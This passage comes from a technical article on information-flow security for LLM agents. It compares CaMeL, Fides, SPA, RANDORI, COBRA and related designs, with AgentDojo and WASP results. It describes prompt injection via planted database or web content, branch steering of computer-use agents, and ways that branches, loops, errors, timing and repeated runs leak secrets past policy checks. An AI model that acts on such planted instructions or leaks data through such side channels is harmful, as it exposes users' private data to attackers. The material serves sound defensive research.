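A member of the public can't read either value and so can't tell them apart, but can read the test's answers, which differ. The answers reveal that the second value contains something for the doctor only, a fact that was confidential to staff. If there is only one label above public, every value the public can't read has that label, so the test gives the same answer for all of them.

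Garby and colleagues give two replacements. The strong test, `k??e`, labels its answer pc ⊔ k. In the example, the answers then have the label M, so the public can't read them. Testing whether something is public still gives a public answer, which is safe because two values that look the same to the public are either both public or both not public.

The other replacement, `assert k e`, returns an empty value if the label is low enough and otherwise runs forever. It never returns "false", so its answer is the same in any two runs that finish. Programs need it because a strong test's answer sometimes has too high a label. For example, in a system that tracks both secrecy and trust, a program checks that data isn't secret by testing it against the label for public but untrusted data, and a strong test against that label returns an untrusted answer. An `assert` keeps the answer trusted, but the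 program never gets past a failed check.

The first theorem holds for programs that never test labels, that use only one label above the lowest, or that test labels only through these two replacements. In the later version, the basic test already labels its answer pc ⊔ k, so this exception is no longer needed.

The same problem can arise when an agent reports a blocked call to its model. The message "permission denied" reveals the result of a check on the data's label. Suppose the model tries to forward the newest email and uses the result to decide whether to visit a public website. The site's operator may learn whether the email was secret, even if the model never saw its text.

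### A working agent

Garby and colleagues also built an agent, RANDORI, on top of the calculus. It writes a program of tool calls before it sees any data, then runs that program with labels enabled. They tested it on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, with nine attacks on each task and three language models. Two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

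CaMeL, an earlier agent with a similar design, completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks with its policies on. RANDORI completed about twice as many, but it has the advantage that its programs may *endorse* untrusted data, or mark it as trusted. Three of the tasks require the agent to act on a file's contents, which it can't do without endorsement. Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

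These results show that an agent can do useful work under rules that track every decision. However, the banking attacks test integrity, since they try to make the agent send money or change something. The results therefore don't show how many tasks an agent could complete if no public call could depend on a secret. RANDORI is also less useful because a program stops at an information-flow error and can't catch it, so the model gets no chance to correct a plan that breaks a rule.

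### Runs that stop, and visible steps along the way

Both versions of the theorem compare the results of finished runs. Askarov and colleagues warn that such conditions are unsuitable when an attacker can see a program's output before it ends, and a real agent's emails are sent long before its run ends. A program that published the secret and then looped forever would meet such a condition because it never finishes. Likewise, the theorem alone doesn't rule out an agent that sends the letter and then hangs, though a label check in the email tool would still stop it.

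Their own condition for deterministic programs also covers output produced while the program runs. For given public inputs, every possible output must be a beginning of the same sequence, and the secret may affect only where the program stops. Whatever the letter said, a website's operator would see the same requests in the same order until the agent stopped, which would remove the leaks through the choice of page, the choice of tool and the order of requests.

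The number of requests could still reveal the condition, as in the program that printed zeros until it hung. If an agent plans three routine visits to a website, and a check before each one may stop the run, it can make zero to three visits, with a different number for each condition.

The crude order rule does better here if labels are fixed in advance. It blocks the first public call after a secret read, and that point is the same whatever the secret is. The observer sees no calls after the read, so an endless loop later in the run makes no difference to what they see. The calculus allows public calls after a secret read, so an observer can notice when a loop prevents them.

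How much this matters depends partly on who wrote the program. Bay and Askarov observe in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* that the weaker guarantee can be reasonable for code trusted not to exploit these leaks aggressively, but that untrusted code needs a stronger one. Code from a language model seems closer to untrusted code if an attacker's text can influence the model. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* notes that published attacks through termination and timing work in practice.

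Neither version of the calculus models time. Suppose the assistant reads the letter in a forked conversation and then checks the weather. If the model spends two seconds on a letter that names A and nine seconds on one that names C, the weather site may receive its request seven seconds later for C. The theorem doesn't forbid this, because the request is the same in both cases, but the order rule would have blocked it.

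### Tools outside the program

In the calculus, tools and data sources are part of the program. An outbox, for example, is a record that the program passes from one function to the next, with labels on its contents. But a real tool such as a website can change between two visits, respond to a request by contacting another company, or keep information that affects a later run. Garby and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they leave the developer to label each source correctly and put a check wherever data can leave. If a "private" search tool forwards its queries to an outside provider without the developer's knowledge, the theorem can hold while the agent leaks data.

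*PACE* (2026) sets out what a proof of noninterference would need for a single call instead of the whole system. Suppose ordinary code computes the call's content from a secret *s* and inputs *v* that the model chose. The proof must show that *s* doesn't affect the content, whether the code reaches the call, whether it finishes, or any metadata that an observer can see. Even then, the call could leak the secret if the model's choice of *v* depends on it, and ruling that out requires noninterference for the model itself.

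## Does fixing the plan before reading any data remove the leak?

RANDORI, the agent built on the labeled calculus, writes its whole program of tool calls before it sees any data, so secrets it reads later can't influence what it writes. This removes the leak if the program is a plain list of calls, nothing in the run fails because of a secret, and the request contains no secrets. But if the program has a branch or loop that depends on a secret, the agent's actions can still reveal it.

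### The text of a plan and the path through it

The text of a plan is the program that the planner writes, and the path is the sequence of calls that the agent makes when it runs the program. Writing the text in advance doesn't fix the path if the program contains an `if`, because the agent doesn't pick a branch until it has the data.

A straight-line plan has no branches or loops, so there is only one path through it. Here is one for the medical assistant:

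```
1  letter  := read_letter()
2  summary := ask_quarantined("Summarise this letter", letter)
3  save_note(summary)
4  open_front_page()
```

The user asked for a summary of the letter and a look at the health website, and the planner can write all four lines from that request. When the agent runs them, a quarantined model reads the letter, and the summary gets the label "secret". The note in the user's private files depends on the letter, but the website's operator sees one visit to the front page whichever condition the letter names.

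A straight-line plan could also contain `open_page(number)`, where `number` is the quarantined model's answer to a question about the letter. The call would reveal the condition through its argument, so the agent still needs label checks. Since `number` is secret and the website is public, the check blocks the call for every letter.

### Why a straight-line plan doesn't leak

Suppose that a check guards every call whose effects the observer can see, and that it lets only public arguments through. Run the same plan twice, with the same public inputs but different letters. After each step, three things are true:

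1. Both runs have called the same tools in the same order.
2. Every variable labeled public has the same value in both runs.
3. The observer has seen the same things in both runs.

All three statements are true at the start because nothing has happened yet. The next line of the plan is the same in both runs, so the agent calls the same tool and names the same variables as arguments. If the observer can see the call's effects, the check ensures that its arguments are public, so the arguments and the effects are the same in both runs. If the observer can't see the effects, the call changes nothing in the observer's view. The result gets a public label only if everything that went into it was public, in which case it's the same in both runs. The three statements are therefore still true after this step, and the same argument applies to each remaining step of the plan.

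The third statement, at the end of the run, is noninterference. Argument checks like those in Fides guarantee only explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover what the choice of path reveals. A straight-line plan has no choice of path, so checking the arguments is enough. The plan is also less restrictive than the rule against public calls after a secret read, because the assistant can still visit the front page after opening the letter.

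In Fides, the planner could count the hidden variables in a list and act on the count. Writing the whole plan before the first tool call also prevents this, because the planner finishes before there are any results to count.

The argument holds only if every run finishes the plan or stops at the same step whatever the secret is, and only if the planner reads nothing secret. As with the calculus, the tools must also be labeled correctly. The argument does not cover leaks through timing.

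### Errors, refusals and delays

Consider a plan that puts the next hospital appointment in the user's private calendar:

```
1  letter := read_letter()
2  date   := ask_quarantined("When is the next appointment?", letter)
3  add_to_calendar(date)
4  open_front_page()
```

Suppose condition A needs no follow-up, so letters about A contain no date. If line 3 fails without a date and the agent then stops, the website gets a visit for B, C and D but none for A. The operator learns 0.81 bits on average, the same amount as from the assistant that chose whether to visit. The check on line 4 finds nothing to block, because the call has no arguments.

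Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest having tools return errors as ordinary values instead of raising exceptions. The calendar tool would then report that it had no date to add, and the agent would continue to line 4. Moving the visit to the top of the plan would also work, because the operator would see it before anything could fail.

A refusal can leak information just as an error can. Suppose each letter has a list of people allowed to read it, and the hospital leaves family members off the list for letters about condition D. The plan forwards the letter to the user's partner and then opens the front page. If the letter is about D, the check blocks the forwarding, the agent stops, and the operator sees no visit. The leak occurs because the labels depend on the letter's content, as in the newest-email example, so giving every letter the same labels would prevent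 it.

Running time can also reveal a secret, even if every run finishes. Suppose the plan opens the front page both before and after the quarantined model summarises the letter. If letters about D are much longer than the rest, a long gap between the visits suggests D. Tallam and Miller recommend padding sensitive steps to their longest possible running time, which would make every summary take as long as the slowest one.

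### Secrets in the request or in memory

The user might write, "My letter says I have condition A. Find me some information about it." The planner can answer this with a single line, `open_page(1)`. The plan is straight-line and the agent reads no private data, but the operator still learns the diagnosis because the planner read it in the request before choosing the page.

The agent's memory can cause the same problem. If the memory always adds "the user has condition A" to the planner's instructions, even a request like "find me something to read" may produce a plan that opens page 1. Fixing the plan first protects only secrets that the agent reads afterward.

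It's easy to break this condition by accident when agents work together, because one agent's data can become another agent's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates this with three agents that each used CaMeL, a system that fixes the plan in advance. The user asked for some job applications to be summarised and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the applications through a database agent, had a quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary into its instructions for a notification agent, whose planner then read it as part of the request.

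The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The plans of the first two agents didn't change, but the notification agent added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A secret can affect an agent's plan in the same way, even without an attacker. If the medical assistant wrote "tell the user about this letter" to a second agent and pasted in the letter, the second agent's plan could depend on the diagnosis.

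The remedy in this case is to send instructions and data separately, so that the second planner sees only the name of a variable. In tests on a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel. So this failure was rare in those tasks, at least under that attack. But Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, it is possible in any such hierarchy of agents where a tool can return untrusted data.

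### Adding an if and a loop

Now let the planner use a branch:

```
1  letter    := read_letter()
2  condition := ask_quarantined("Which condition does this name?", letter)
3  if condition ≠ "A" then open_front_page()
```

The planner hasn't seen the letter, and the text of the plan is the same for all four conditions. But the operator sees a visit for B, C and D and none for A, so the plan leaks as much as an agent that read the letter and then decided. The proof fails because it requires the next call to be the same in both runs, and after line 2 one run calls `open_front_page()` while the other finishes.

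A loop can leak more. Suppose that letters about A, B, C and D list zero, one, two and three appointments, and the plan checks the health website once for each:

```
3  for each appointment in appointments do open_front_page()
```

The operator can learn the condition by counting the visits, which reveals two bits of information. Tallam and Miller give an even simpler example, a loop that fetches the same address n times, where n is the secret. Every request is identical, so only the number of entries in the website's access log reveals the secret.

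A fixed plan limits the leak. If the observer can tell apart at most N paths through the plan, one run can reveal at most log₂ N bits through the choice of path. A plan with three separate `if` statements has up to eight paths, so it can reveal up to three bits. Someone could work out this limit before running the plan, which isn't possible when an agent decides on each call as it goes. But the limit can be high. If the plan loops over 100 emails and opens one of two public pages for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths, so a run could reveal 100 bits. An attacker who can influence the data may also be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

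### How many tasks need a branch?

Costa and colleagues define the tasks that a straight-line plan can handle. A task *t* consists of a user's request, a list of tools and a set *D* of possible states of the data. Write *solve(t, d)* for the set of traces that complete the task when the data are in state *d*, where each trace includes the final answer to the user. The task is data-independent if

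> ⋂ *solve(t, d)* ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*.

In other words, a task is data-independent if there is a trace that works in every state, and data-dependent otherwise. This fits their examples only if two calls count as the same when they pass on the same variable, even if its contents differ. "Send my top three emails to a colleague" is then data-independent, even though the agent sends different text every day. "If one of my emails asks for a meeting, create a calendar event" is data-dependent, because the agent should create an event only in some states.

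Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo by hand:

| Suite | Data-independent, no model has to read the data | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

That makes about 20 data-dependent tasks, or a fifth of the benchmark. (The figures are approximate because the published list puts one Slack task in two categories.) A straight-line plan could therefore in principle handle most office and travel tasks, but only a little over half of the banking and Slack tasks. The share depends heavily on the benchmark. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WASP security benchmark consists entirely of data-independent tasks, and that the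 paper's agent completed tasks there without needing a person to approve any action.

These shares don't measure how often an agent would leak a secret. In one travel task, the agent should book a hotel only if its rating is above 4. The task is data-dependent, but the rating is public, so branching on it reveals nothing confidential. In a banking task, the agent should change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The transactions are private, but an outsider might not be able to see the password change. A task forces a leak only if a secret has to determine a call that the observer can see, and the classification doesn't record whether the data is secret or whether the call is visible.

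A model may also fail to write a straight-line plan even when one is possible. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that could pass untrusted data from one tool to another but couldn't read it or have a quarantined model read it. The agent could still read trusted data. With OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 24.5% of the workspace tasks, about half the share in the first column of the table. With GPT-4o, it completed 43% of the travel tasks, although none of them should have been possible, partly because it guessed. For example, it recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings.

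Branches and loops let a fixed plan cover some data-dependent tasks, such as the hotel booking, but they don't help when the data contain the instructions. If the user says "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", the plan would need a branch for every task that might be on the list. The banking tasks that tell the agent to act on a file's contents have the same problem.

### CaMeL, f-secure and ACE

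Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. As later papers describe it, a privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request and a description of the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted data when the program needs it to. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

These later papers seem to disagree on whether CaMeL's plan depends on what its tools return. Kolluri and colleagues state that it cannot, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues write that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, though it can't add new ones. Both are right if Kolluri and colleagues mean the text of the plan and Peters-Gill and colleagues mean the path the program takes through it. Kolluri and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with Fides, whose planner can add new calls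 after reading a result. CaMeL's privileged model can't do that, but its program can contain an `if`, so the branch it takes can still leak information.

CaMeL blocks some of these leaks. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the July version of their work on the calculus, gives the example of a program that emails an attacker if the user's bank balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because the test reads the balance, which gives the call a secret program-counter (pc) label. However, CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch that the program takes, so a program with two conditionals can leak the secret undetected, as with other purely dynamic trackers.

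Garby and colleagues also found a leak outside the interpreter. The interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that can try again after the policy blocks an attempt, and nothing tracks labels in that loop. Each attempt can leak one bit, so a program that tests a different property of the secret each time could reveal all of it.

Tallam and Miller propose that CaMeL switch to a "STRICT" mode whenever a secret determines how many times a loop runs, which suggests that the mode isn't always on. It would block tool calls that change something or prompt the user to confirm them. This might not stop the leak in their own example, since fetching a web page may count as only reading. They also suggest capping the number of repetitions. A cap of three would still let the medical assistant make zero to three visits, which is enough to reveal the condition to the operator. They didn't test any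 of these proposals against an attack.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, an older design that plans a few steps at a time. It separates a planner that may see only trusted information from a rule-based executor that may see anything. Wu and colleagues prove that untrusted data can't compromise the sequence of steps, although Costa and colleagues say that the working system lets implicit flows affect plans. Even if the proof fully covered the working system, it concerns trust, not secrecy. The planner could read a letter from a hospital that the user trusts, then choose a web page to match the diagnosis.

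ACE, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, guards against manipulation through tool descriptions, which a planner would otherwise read before any data arrive. A tool's supplier can write a description that makes the planner more likely to use the tool. ACE first has a model invent "abstract" tools from the user's request alone, and the planner writes its plan for those. A later stage matches each abstract tool to a real one, and ACE then verifies the plan and runs it. This could also help with secrecy, because the list of tools is itself private if, for example, a user has installed an app for people with condition A. A planner that doesn't see the list can't base its plan on it. The matching stage does see the list, though, so the choice of real tools could still depend on it.

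### How SPA checks every branch

*SPA* describes a system that allows branches but checks them all before making any call. Girrens and Wang, who designed it, have the planner write one complete plan per request in a small language with six kinds of step:

| Step | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| `retrieve` | loads a result that an earlier request stored |
| `tool` | calls an external tool |
| `q-llm` | has a quarantined model read some data and answer in a set format |
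| `display` | shows something to the user |
| `condition` | runs one of two branches, depending on a test |
| `loop` | runs the same steps for each item in a collection |

The planner gets one attempt. If its plan breaks a rule, SPA ends the request without returning the reason, so the planner can't keep adjusting a bad plan until the checker accepts it. The plan language is deliberately limited so that the checker can determine from the text which data each step depends on. Arguments can be fixed values, variables or parts of variables, but the plan can't do arithmetic or call functions of its own. Tests are simple comparisons, and a plan has to nest them to express "and".

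The checker goes through the plan with a pc label, which starts as the label of the user's request. Each step gets an effective label:

> effective label = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the variables that the step uses. A tool call passes only if its effective label is no higher than the highest label that the tool may receive. There is a matching rule for trust, under which an untrusted input, or an untrusted decision to make the call, can rule out a sensitive tool. As in static checkers for ordinary programs, the pc label rises in both branches of a condition to include the label of the test. Inside a loop, it rises to include the label of the collection.

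Consider this plan, in which L is public and H is secret as before:

```
1  tool       read_letter()  → letter
2  q-llm      "Which condition does this name?", letter  → answer
3  tool       open_front_page()
4  condition  answer = "A"
5    if so:     tool  save_note("No follow-up needed")
6    if not:    tool  download_leaflet()
```

| Step | pc label | Labels of inputs | Effective label | Highest label allowed | Result |
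| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L | none | L | H | passes, and `letter` is H |
| 2 | L | H | H | no limit | `answer` is H |
| 3 | L | none | L | L | passes |
| 4 | L | H | H | no limit | pc label rises to H in both branches |
| 5 | H | L | H | H | passes |
| 6 | H | none | H | L | fails |

The call on line 6 has no arguments, so the basic Fides rule would allow it. SPA rejects the call because a secret determines whether it runs, and rejects the entire plan before the agent opens the letter. The operator sees no request, whatever the letter says, and the refusal reveals nothing about the letter because it depends only on the plan and the labels. A plan without lines 4 to 6 would pass, and the agent could visit the front page after reading the letter.

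SPA also avoids the problem of the branch that doesn't run. The checker examines both branches, and a variable created inside one of them disappears when the branch ends, so a later test in the plan can't reveal which branch the agent took.

The pc label's starting value protects secrets in the request, if someone labels the request correctly. If the request is secret, every step and fixed value in the plan is secret too, and the checker blocks every public call. This would stop the assistant from opening page 1 for a user who had typed in the diagnosis, but it would also stop any other use of the public web for that request.

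### Where SPA can still leak

SPA stops a run if a tool fails, if a value has the wrong format, or if the plan tries to read a missing part of a value. The calendar plan can therefore leak in SPA too. If the quarantined model returns nothing for a letter without an appointment, and the plan then tries to read an appointment date, the run stops before the visit on the last line.

The planner's instructions reduce this risk by telling it to test whether a value exists before using part of it. A planner that follows them puts the calendar entry inside a condition and can leave the visit after the condition, so the visit happens for every letter. But the checker doesn't require the test, and a tool can fail for reasons that no test would catch. Girrens and Wang don't prove that a plan that passes their checks satisfies noninterference.

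A failure could also affect later requests. When a run succeeds, SPA stores the results with their labels. The next planner receives a description of each result, which the earlier planner wrote before anything ran, but not the result itself. This keeps the diagnosis out of the next plan. If a run fails, SPA stores nothing, so the missing description reveals to the next planner that something went wrong. Suppose the user asks on Monday for the date of the next appointment, and on Tuesday for help with the week's travel. If Monday's run succeeded, Tuesday's plan may visit a public transport website for the trip to the hospital. If it failed because the letter gave no date, the plan may leave out that visit.

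Hiding stored results from the planner seems to reduce task completion only slightly. Girrens and Wang turned the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests and ran them without label checks. SPA completed 62.5% of the tasks when the planner saw only descriptions and 65.9% when it also saw the results. The effect varied widely by domain, though. Seeing the results raised completion from 56.2% to 81.3% on banking tasks but lowered it from 70% to 50% on travel tasks, of which there were only 20.

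### What the checks cost

Girrens and Wang also tested SPA on the original AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-5.4-nano. They ran each of the 97 tasks without an attack and did 949 more runs with instructions planted in the data.

| Tools that the planner sees | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Real | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
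| Abstract | off | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Abstract | on | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Fixing the plan stopped nearly all the attacks even without label checks. Only four succeeded, all against the same banking task. In each case, the quarantined model read the planted text and its answer reached a sensitive tool as an argument. The four attacks caused three unauthorised transfers and one password change. The label checks stopped all four.

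The versions with abstract tools follow the idea behind ACE. They did badly mainly because SPA couldn't match an invented tool to a real one in about three quarters of the runs. An agent that rarely acts is also hard to attack, so the 0.0% attack success rate is weak evidence of security.

With real tools, the label checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute this mainly to the trust rule rather than the secrecy rule. About 53% of the runs ended because a plan failed the checks, typically by passing untrusted data from one tool to another that required trusted input. SPA gives a whole variable one label and has no way to mark data as trusted after inspecting it, so it rejects many harmless plans of this kind.

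The results for the separate suites support that explanation. Travel, where only 10% of tasks are data-dependent, lost 35 percentage points, while banking, where 43.8% are, lost about 6. If branches were the main problem, banking should have lost more than travel. The actual banking loss may be larger, because AgentDojo counts some banking tasks as complete even if the agent does nothing. With abstract tools, five of them passed without the agent having run a plan.

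Girrens and Wang didn't run SPA with the secrecy rule alone, so the 24-point fall isn't an estimate of the effect of keeping secrets out of an agent's choice of actions. The secrecy rule would reject a plan only if secret data reached a public tool or determined whether the agent called one. The AgentDojo attacks don't test that protection in SPA, just as they don't in Fides and RANDORI.

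## When can an attacker turn a small leak into a large one?

A choice among four pages is enough to reveal the medical letter's two bits. The same choice reveals almost nothing about a long secret such as an encryption key, but a series of choices could reveal all of it. The attacker has to make the agent answer a new question about the secret with each choice. How easily they can do this depends on whether the agent obeys them or only reads what they have written.

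### Well-meant and malicious code

Russo, Sabelfeld and Li argue in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* that implicit flows are often harmless in nonmalicious programs, because an attacker can't use them to extract secrets efficiently. A login program, for example, checks whether a password is correct. Repeating the check with the same password gives the same answer, so an observer learns one bit no matter how many times they watch.

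A malicious program can test a different part of the secret with each choice. A choice among four options carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 64 such choices carry 64 × 2 = 128 bits, the length of a common encryption key. For a key twice as long, the attacker needs only twice as many choices. By contrast, the program that printed zeros until it hung might have to try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

Russo, Sabelfeld and Li therefore recommend full tracking of implicit flows for malicious code, using a type system or a monitor. For well-meant code, they propose a lighter method that tracks explicit flows and looks for certain patterns in the program's structure. Initial studies of industrial code for logging and cleaning up data suggested that this method could avoid excessive false alarms. However, even an inefficient leak can expose a secret as short as the diagnosis.

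An attacker may also be able to extract a long secret from a program they didn't write. In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld consider programs that an attacker can run repeatedly with new inputs. Suppose a program takes a number *i* and runs forever if the *i*th bit of a secret is 1. The program satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference, but each run reveals one bit to anyone who can see whether it finished. An attacker who can see this can learn a 128-bit key in 128 runs by using a different *i* each time.

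### Which kind of program is an agent?

An agent's developer and user usually mean well, but if the model follows a prompt injection, the attacker has in effect written part of the program. The agent then resembles malicious code, and its choices could depend on any secret it can read, even one unrelated to the user's task.

Agents don't always follow an attacker's instructions. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the WASP benchmark, which plants such instructions on a code-hosting site and a discussion forum. Agents that used a browser and chose each action after reading the page took a step towards the attacker's goal in 25.5% of cases, averaged over three models and both sites. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the code-hosting site to 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the forum. None of these agents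 completed an attack. When the agents could also call the sites' programming interfaces, the highest rate of completed attacks was 5.6%, for DeepSeek on the forum.

So an agent under attack is often still a non-malicious program receiving hostile input, much like the programs that Birgisson and Sabelfeld consider. The attacker can't dictate the agent's actions but can influence which facts its choices reveal. That influence is limited because an honest agent chooses actions that help with the task. For example, it has good reason to choose a health article based on the diagnosis, but no reason to choose one based on the digits of an encryption key.

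Honest agents also make mistakes. In the four-reference test, each choice conveyed about 1.6 bits, and even at that rate a 128-bit secret would take at least 80 choices. Honest agents are therefore a poor source of keys, but they can reveal short, task-relevant facts.

### Robust declassification

One possible defense is to prevent the attacker from influencing the leak. The integrity rule in Fides aims to do this by stopping untrusted data from affecting consequential actions. If it succeeds, an attacker can't aim a leak or repeat it with new questions, and any remaining leaks are accidental.

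Robust declassification makes this idea precise. To declassify information is to release it deliberately from secret to public. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, require that attackers be unable to affect what information a program releases or whether it releases any. They give this example, where `z` is secret and the other variables are public:

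```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change `x` can control whether the program releases `z`, and one who can copy another secret into `z` can control what it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

In the formal definition, attackers put their own code into gaps in a trusted program. For an agent, we can use the data they supply instead. Write *trace(a, s)* for the trace that results from attacker-supplied data *a* and secret *s*, with everything else fixed. Leaving aside runs that don't finish, the agent is robust if

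> for all *a*, *a′*, *s* and *s′*: if obs(trace(*a*, *s*)) = obs(trace(*a*, *s′*)), then obs(trace(*a′*, *s*)) = obs(trace(*a′*, *s′*)).

In other words, if the attacker can't tell two secrets apart with one set of data, no other set will help. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches.

Robustness does not limit what the watcher learns. An assistant would be robust if it requested the health page that matched the diagnosis regardless of what the website contained, but the site's operator would still learn the diagnosis every time.

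To enforce the property, Myers and colleagues use a pc label that records how secret and how trusted a decision is. A program may declassify data only if both the data and the decision to release it are trusted. They also let a programmer endorse untrusted data, which gives the attacker some influence over the release.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes a similar comparison for agents, between the real agent and a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak that the real agent has.

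Dongol proves that one way to achieve this is to permanently remove the tools that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof covers finite runs and assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Removing the tools would be a strong defence against the model obeying injections. But if the reference agent also chooses pages to match the diagnosis, the leak through that choice is acceptable under the definition.

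### A website can write the options

The reply assumes that the attacker must corrupt the agent's decision. A website's operator may not need to, because the operator legitimately decides which options the agent can choose from.

The assistant that visits the health site's front page for every condition except A leaks 0.81 bits on average. Suppose the operator adds a separate link for each condition, and the assistant follows the one its user needs. The operator can now tell all four letters apart, and the leakage rises to 2 bits. The agent isn't robust, because changing the page let the operator distinguish letters that had looked the same. Yet the page contains no instructions, and the assistant has done its job. The SNOOP attack used a series of such choices to reconstruct users' questions.

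An integrity rule would stop this only if it counted opening a page as a consequential action. The model then couldn't open another page after reading an untrusted one, so it could do little web research unless it kept the pages' contents in variables.

Many designs therefore treat reading as harmless. For example, Chow and colleagues class a product search as a pure read because it doesn't change the website, even though the shop receives the search terms.

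Another exception in Fides applies when a quarantined model is restricted to a yes-or-no answer. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let such an answer influence a consequential action, even if it comes from untrusted data, reasoning that the data then has at most one bit of influence. That leaves little room for planted instructions, but one bit is enough to choose between two branches of a plan.

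### Choosing a branch of somebody else's plan

In branch steering, an attacker supplies false data that makes an agent take a harmful branch of its plan. The attacker adds no instructions, and the planner wrote the branch for a legitimate reason.

In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues identified this attack while studying computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. These agents usually choose each click after seeing the result of the last. The researchers instead adapted CaMeL's design, so that a planner writes the whole program before anything appears on the screen. When the program runs, a separate vision model describes what is on the screen. Another model compares this description with the result expected in the plan and outputs yes or no, and ordinary code uses that output to pick the next branch.

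The planner has to anticipate many situations. On the AgentDojo tasks, where tools return structured data, plans averaged 3.7 branches and 4.9 tool calls. For computer use, they averaged 39.7 branches and 41.1 calls, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run didn't need.

Those extra branches also raise the limit on what a run can reveal through its path. With 40 two-way tests and no loops, the limit is between 5.4 and 40 bits, depending on how the tests are nested. Most of the tests will check the state of the screen, so a run probably reveals much less than that about a secret.

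The design preserved a fair amount of usefulness. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 57% of 109 tasks within five attempts, though only 28% on the first. Planted instructions could no longer add actions to the plan, but an advertiser could still get the agent to click on an advertisement by disguising it as something the plan had the agent look for on the page.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to check what the first had reported. Attacks got past both. The researchers left out the data policies that CaMeL and Fides normally use, so they tested these designs at their weakest. They argue that such policies would be hard to apply here, because a click at a given position can open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

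### COBRA's limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a defence called COBRA, which checks the request that a click produces instead of trying to interpret the click. Before the agent sees any untrusted content from the current task, the planner writes a branching program and specifies what each branch may do. The planner can limit which sites the agent contacts, which operations it performs there, and which values it sends. During the run, ordinary code checks outgoing web requests and tool calls against the current branch's limits. Permissions from one branch expire when the agent moves to another.

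The researchers also built a benchmark, STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to medical dosages. Some tasks appear in several versions, which gives 199 attack cases. Only 74 of these cases suit agents without COBRA's extra features.

| Agent | Attack cases | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses each action after seeing the screen | 74 | 94.4% |
| Fixed branching plan | 74 | 89.5% |
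| COBRA | 199 | 0% |

A fixed plan therefore gave very little protection against these attacks. For each group of attacks, the researchers turned off the part of COBRA that it targeted, and 55% to 100% of the attacks then succeeded. On tasks without an attack, COBRA kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's performance and blocked a legitimate action in four of 138 cases.

The loss in task performance looks larger in a comparison with agents that can react to the screen. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both model roles in COBRA. A smaller vision model completed 23.5% alone and 36.8% with COBRA, but COBRA also gave it GPT-5 as a planner.

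COBRA's protection depends on how much information the planner has about a website. When the planner had a list of the site's operations, COBRA blocked all 19 WASP attacks that involved an unauthorised request. Without such lists, COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, and all 14 attacks that stayed on a permitted site succeeded.

Even with a list, false data can still choose a branch, despite the 0% result. Zingrillo and colleagues define data-flow integrity as preventing untrusted data from influencing that choice, but COBRA allows a value to select a branch if it satisfies the planned limits. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks a limit then in force. Suppose a plan buys an item if its price is at most $50, and the shop's checkout request contains only the item's number. COBRA can check the shop and the item, but it can't reliably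 check the price, so a false price on the screen could still lead to a purchase.

### Web agents that compile the task first

Chow and colleagues published a related design, Baya, in November 2026. Baya turns the user's request into a Python program before it opens the live website. The program can use only operations from a trusted list, which the researchers wrote by hand for each site. Untrusted data can set the program's variables and determine which branches run, but can't add operations.

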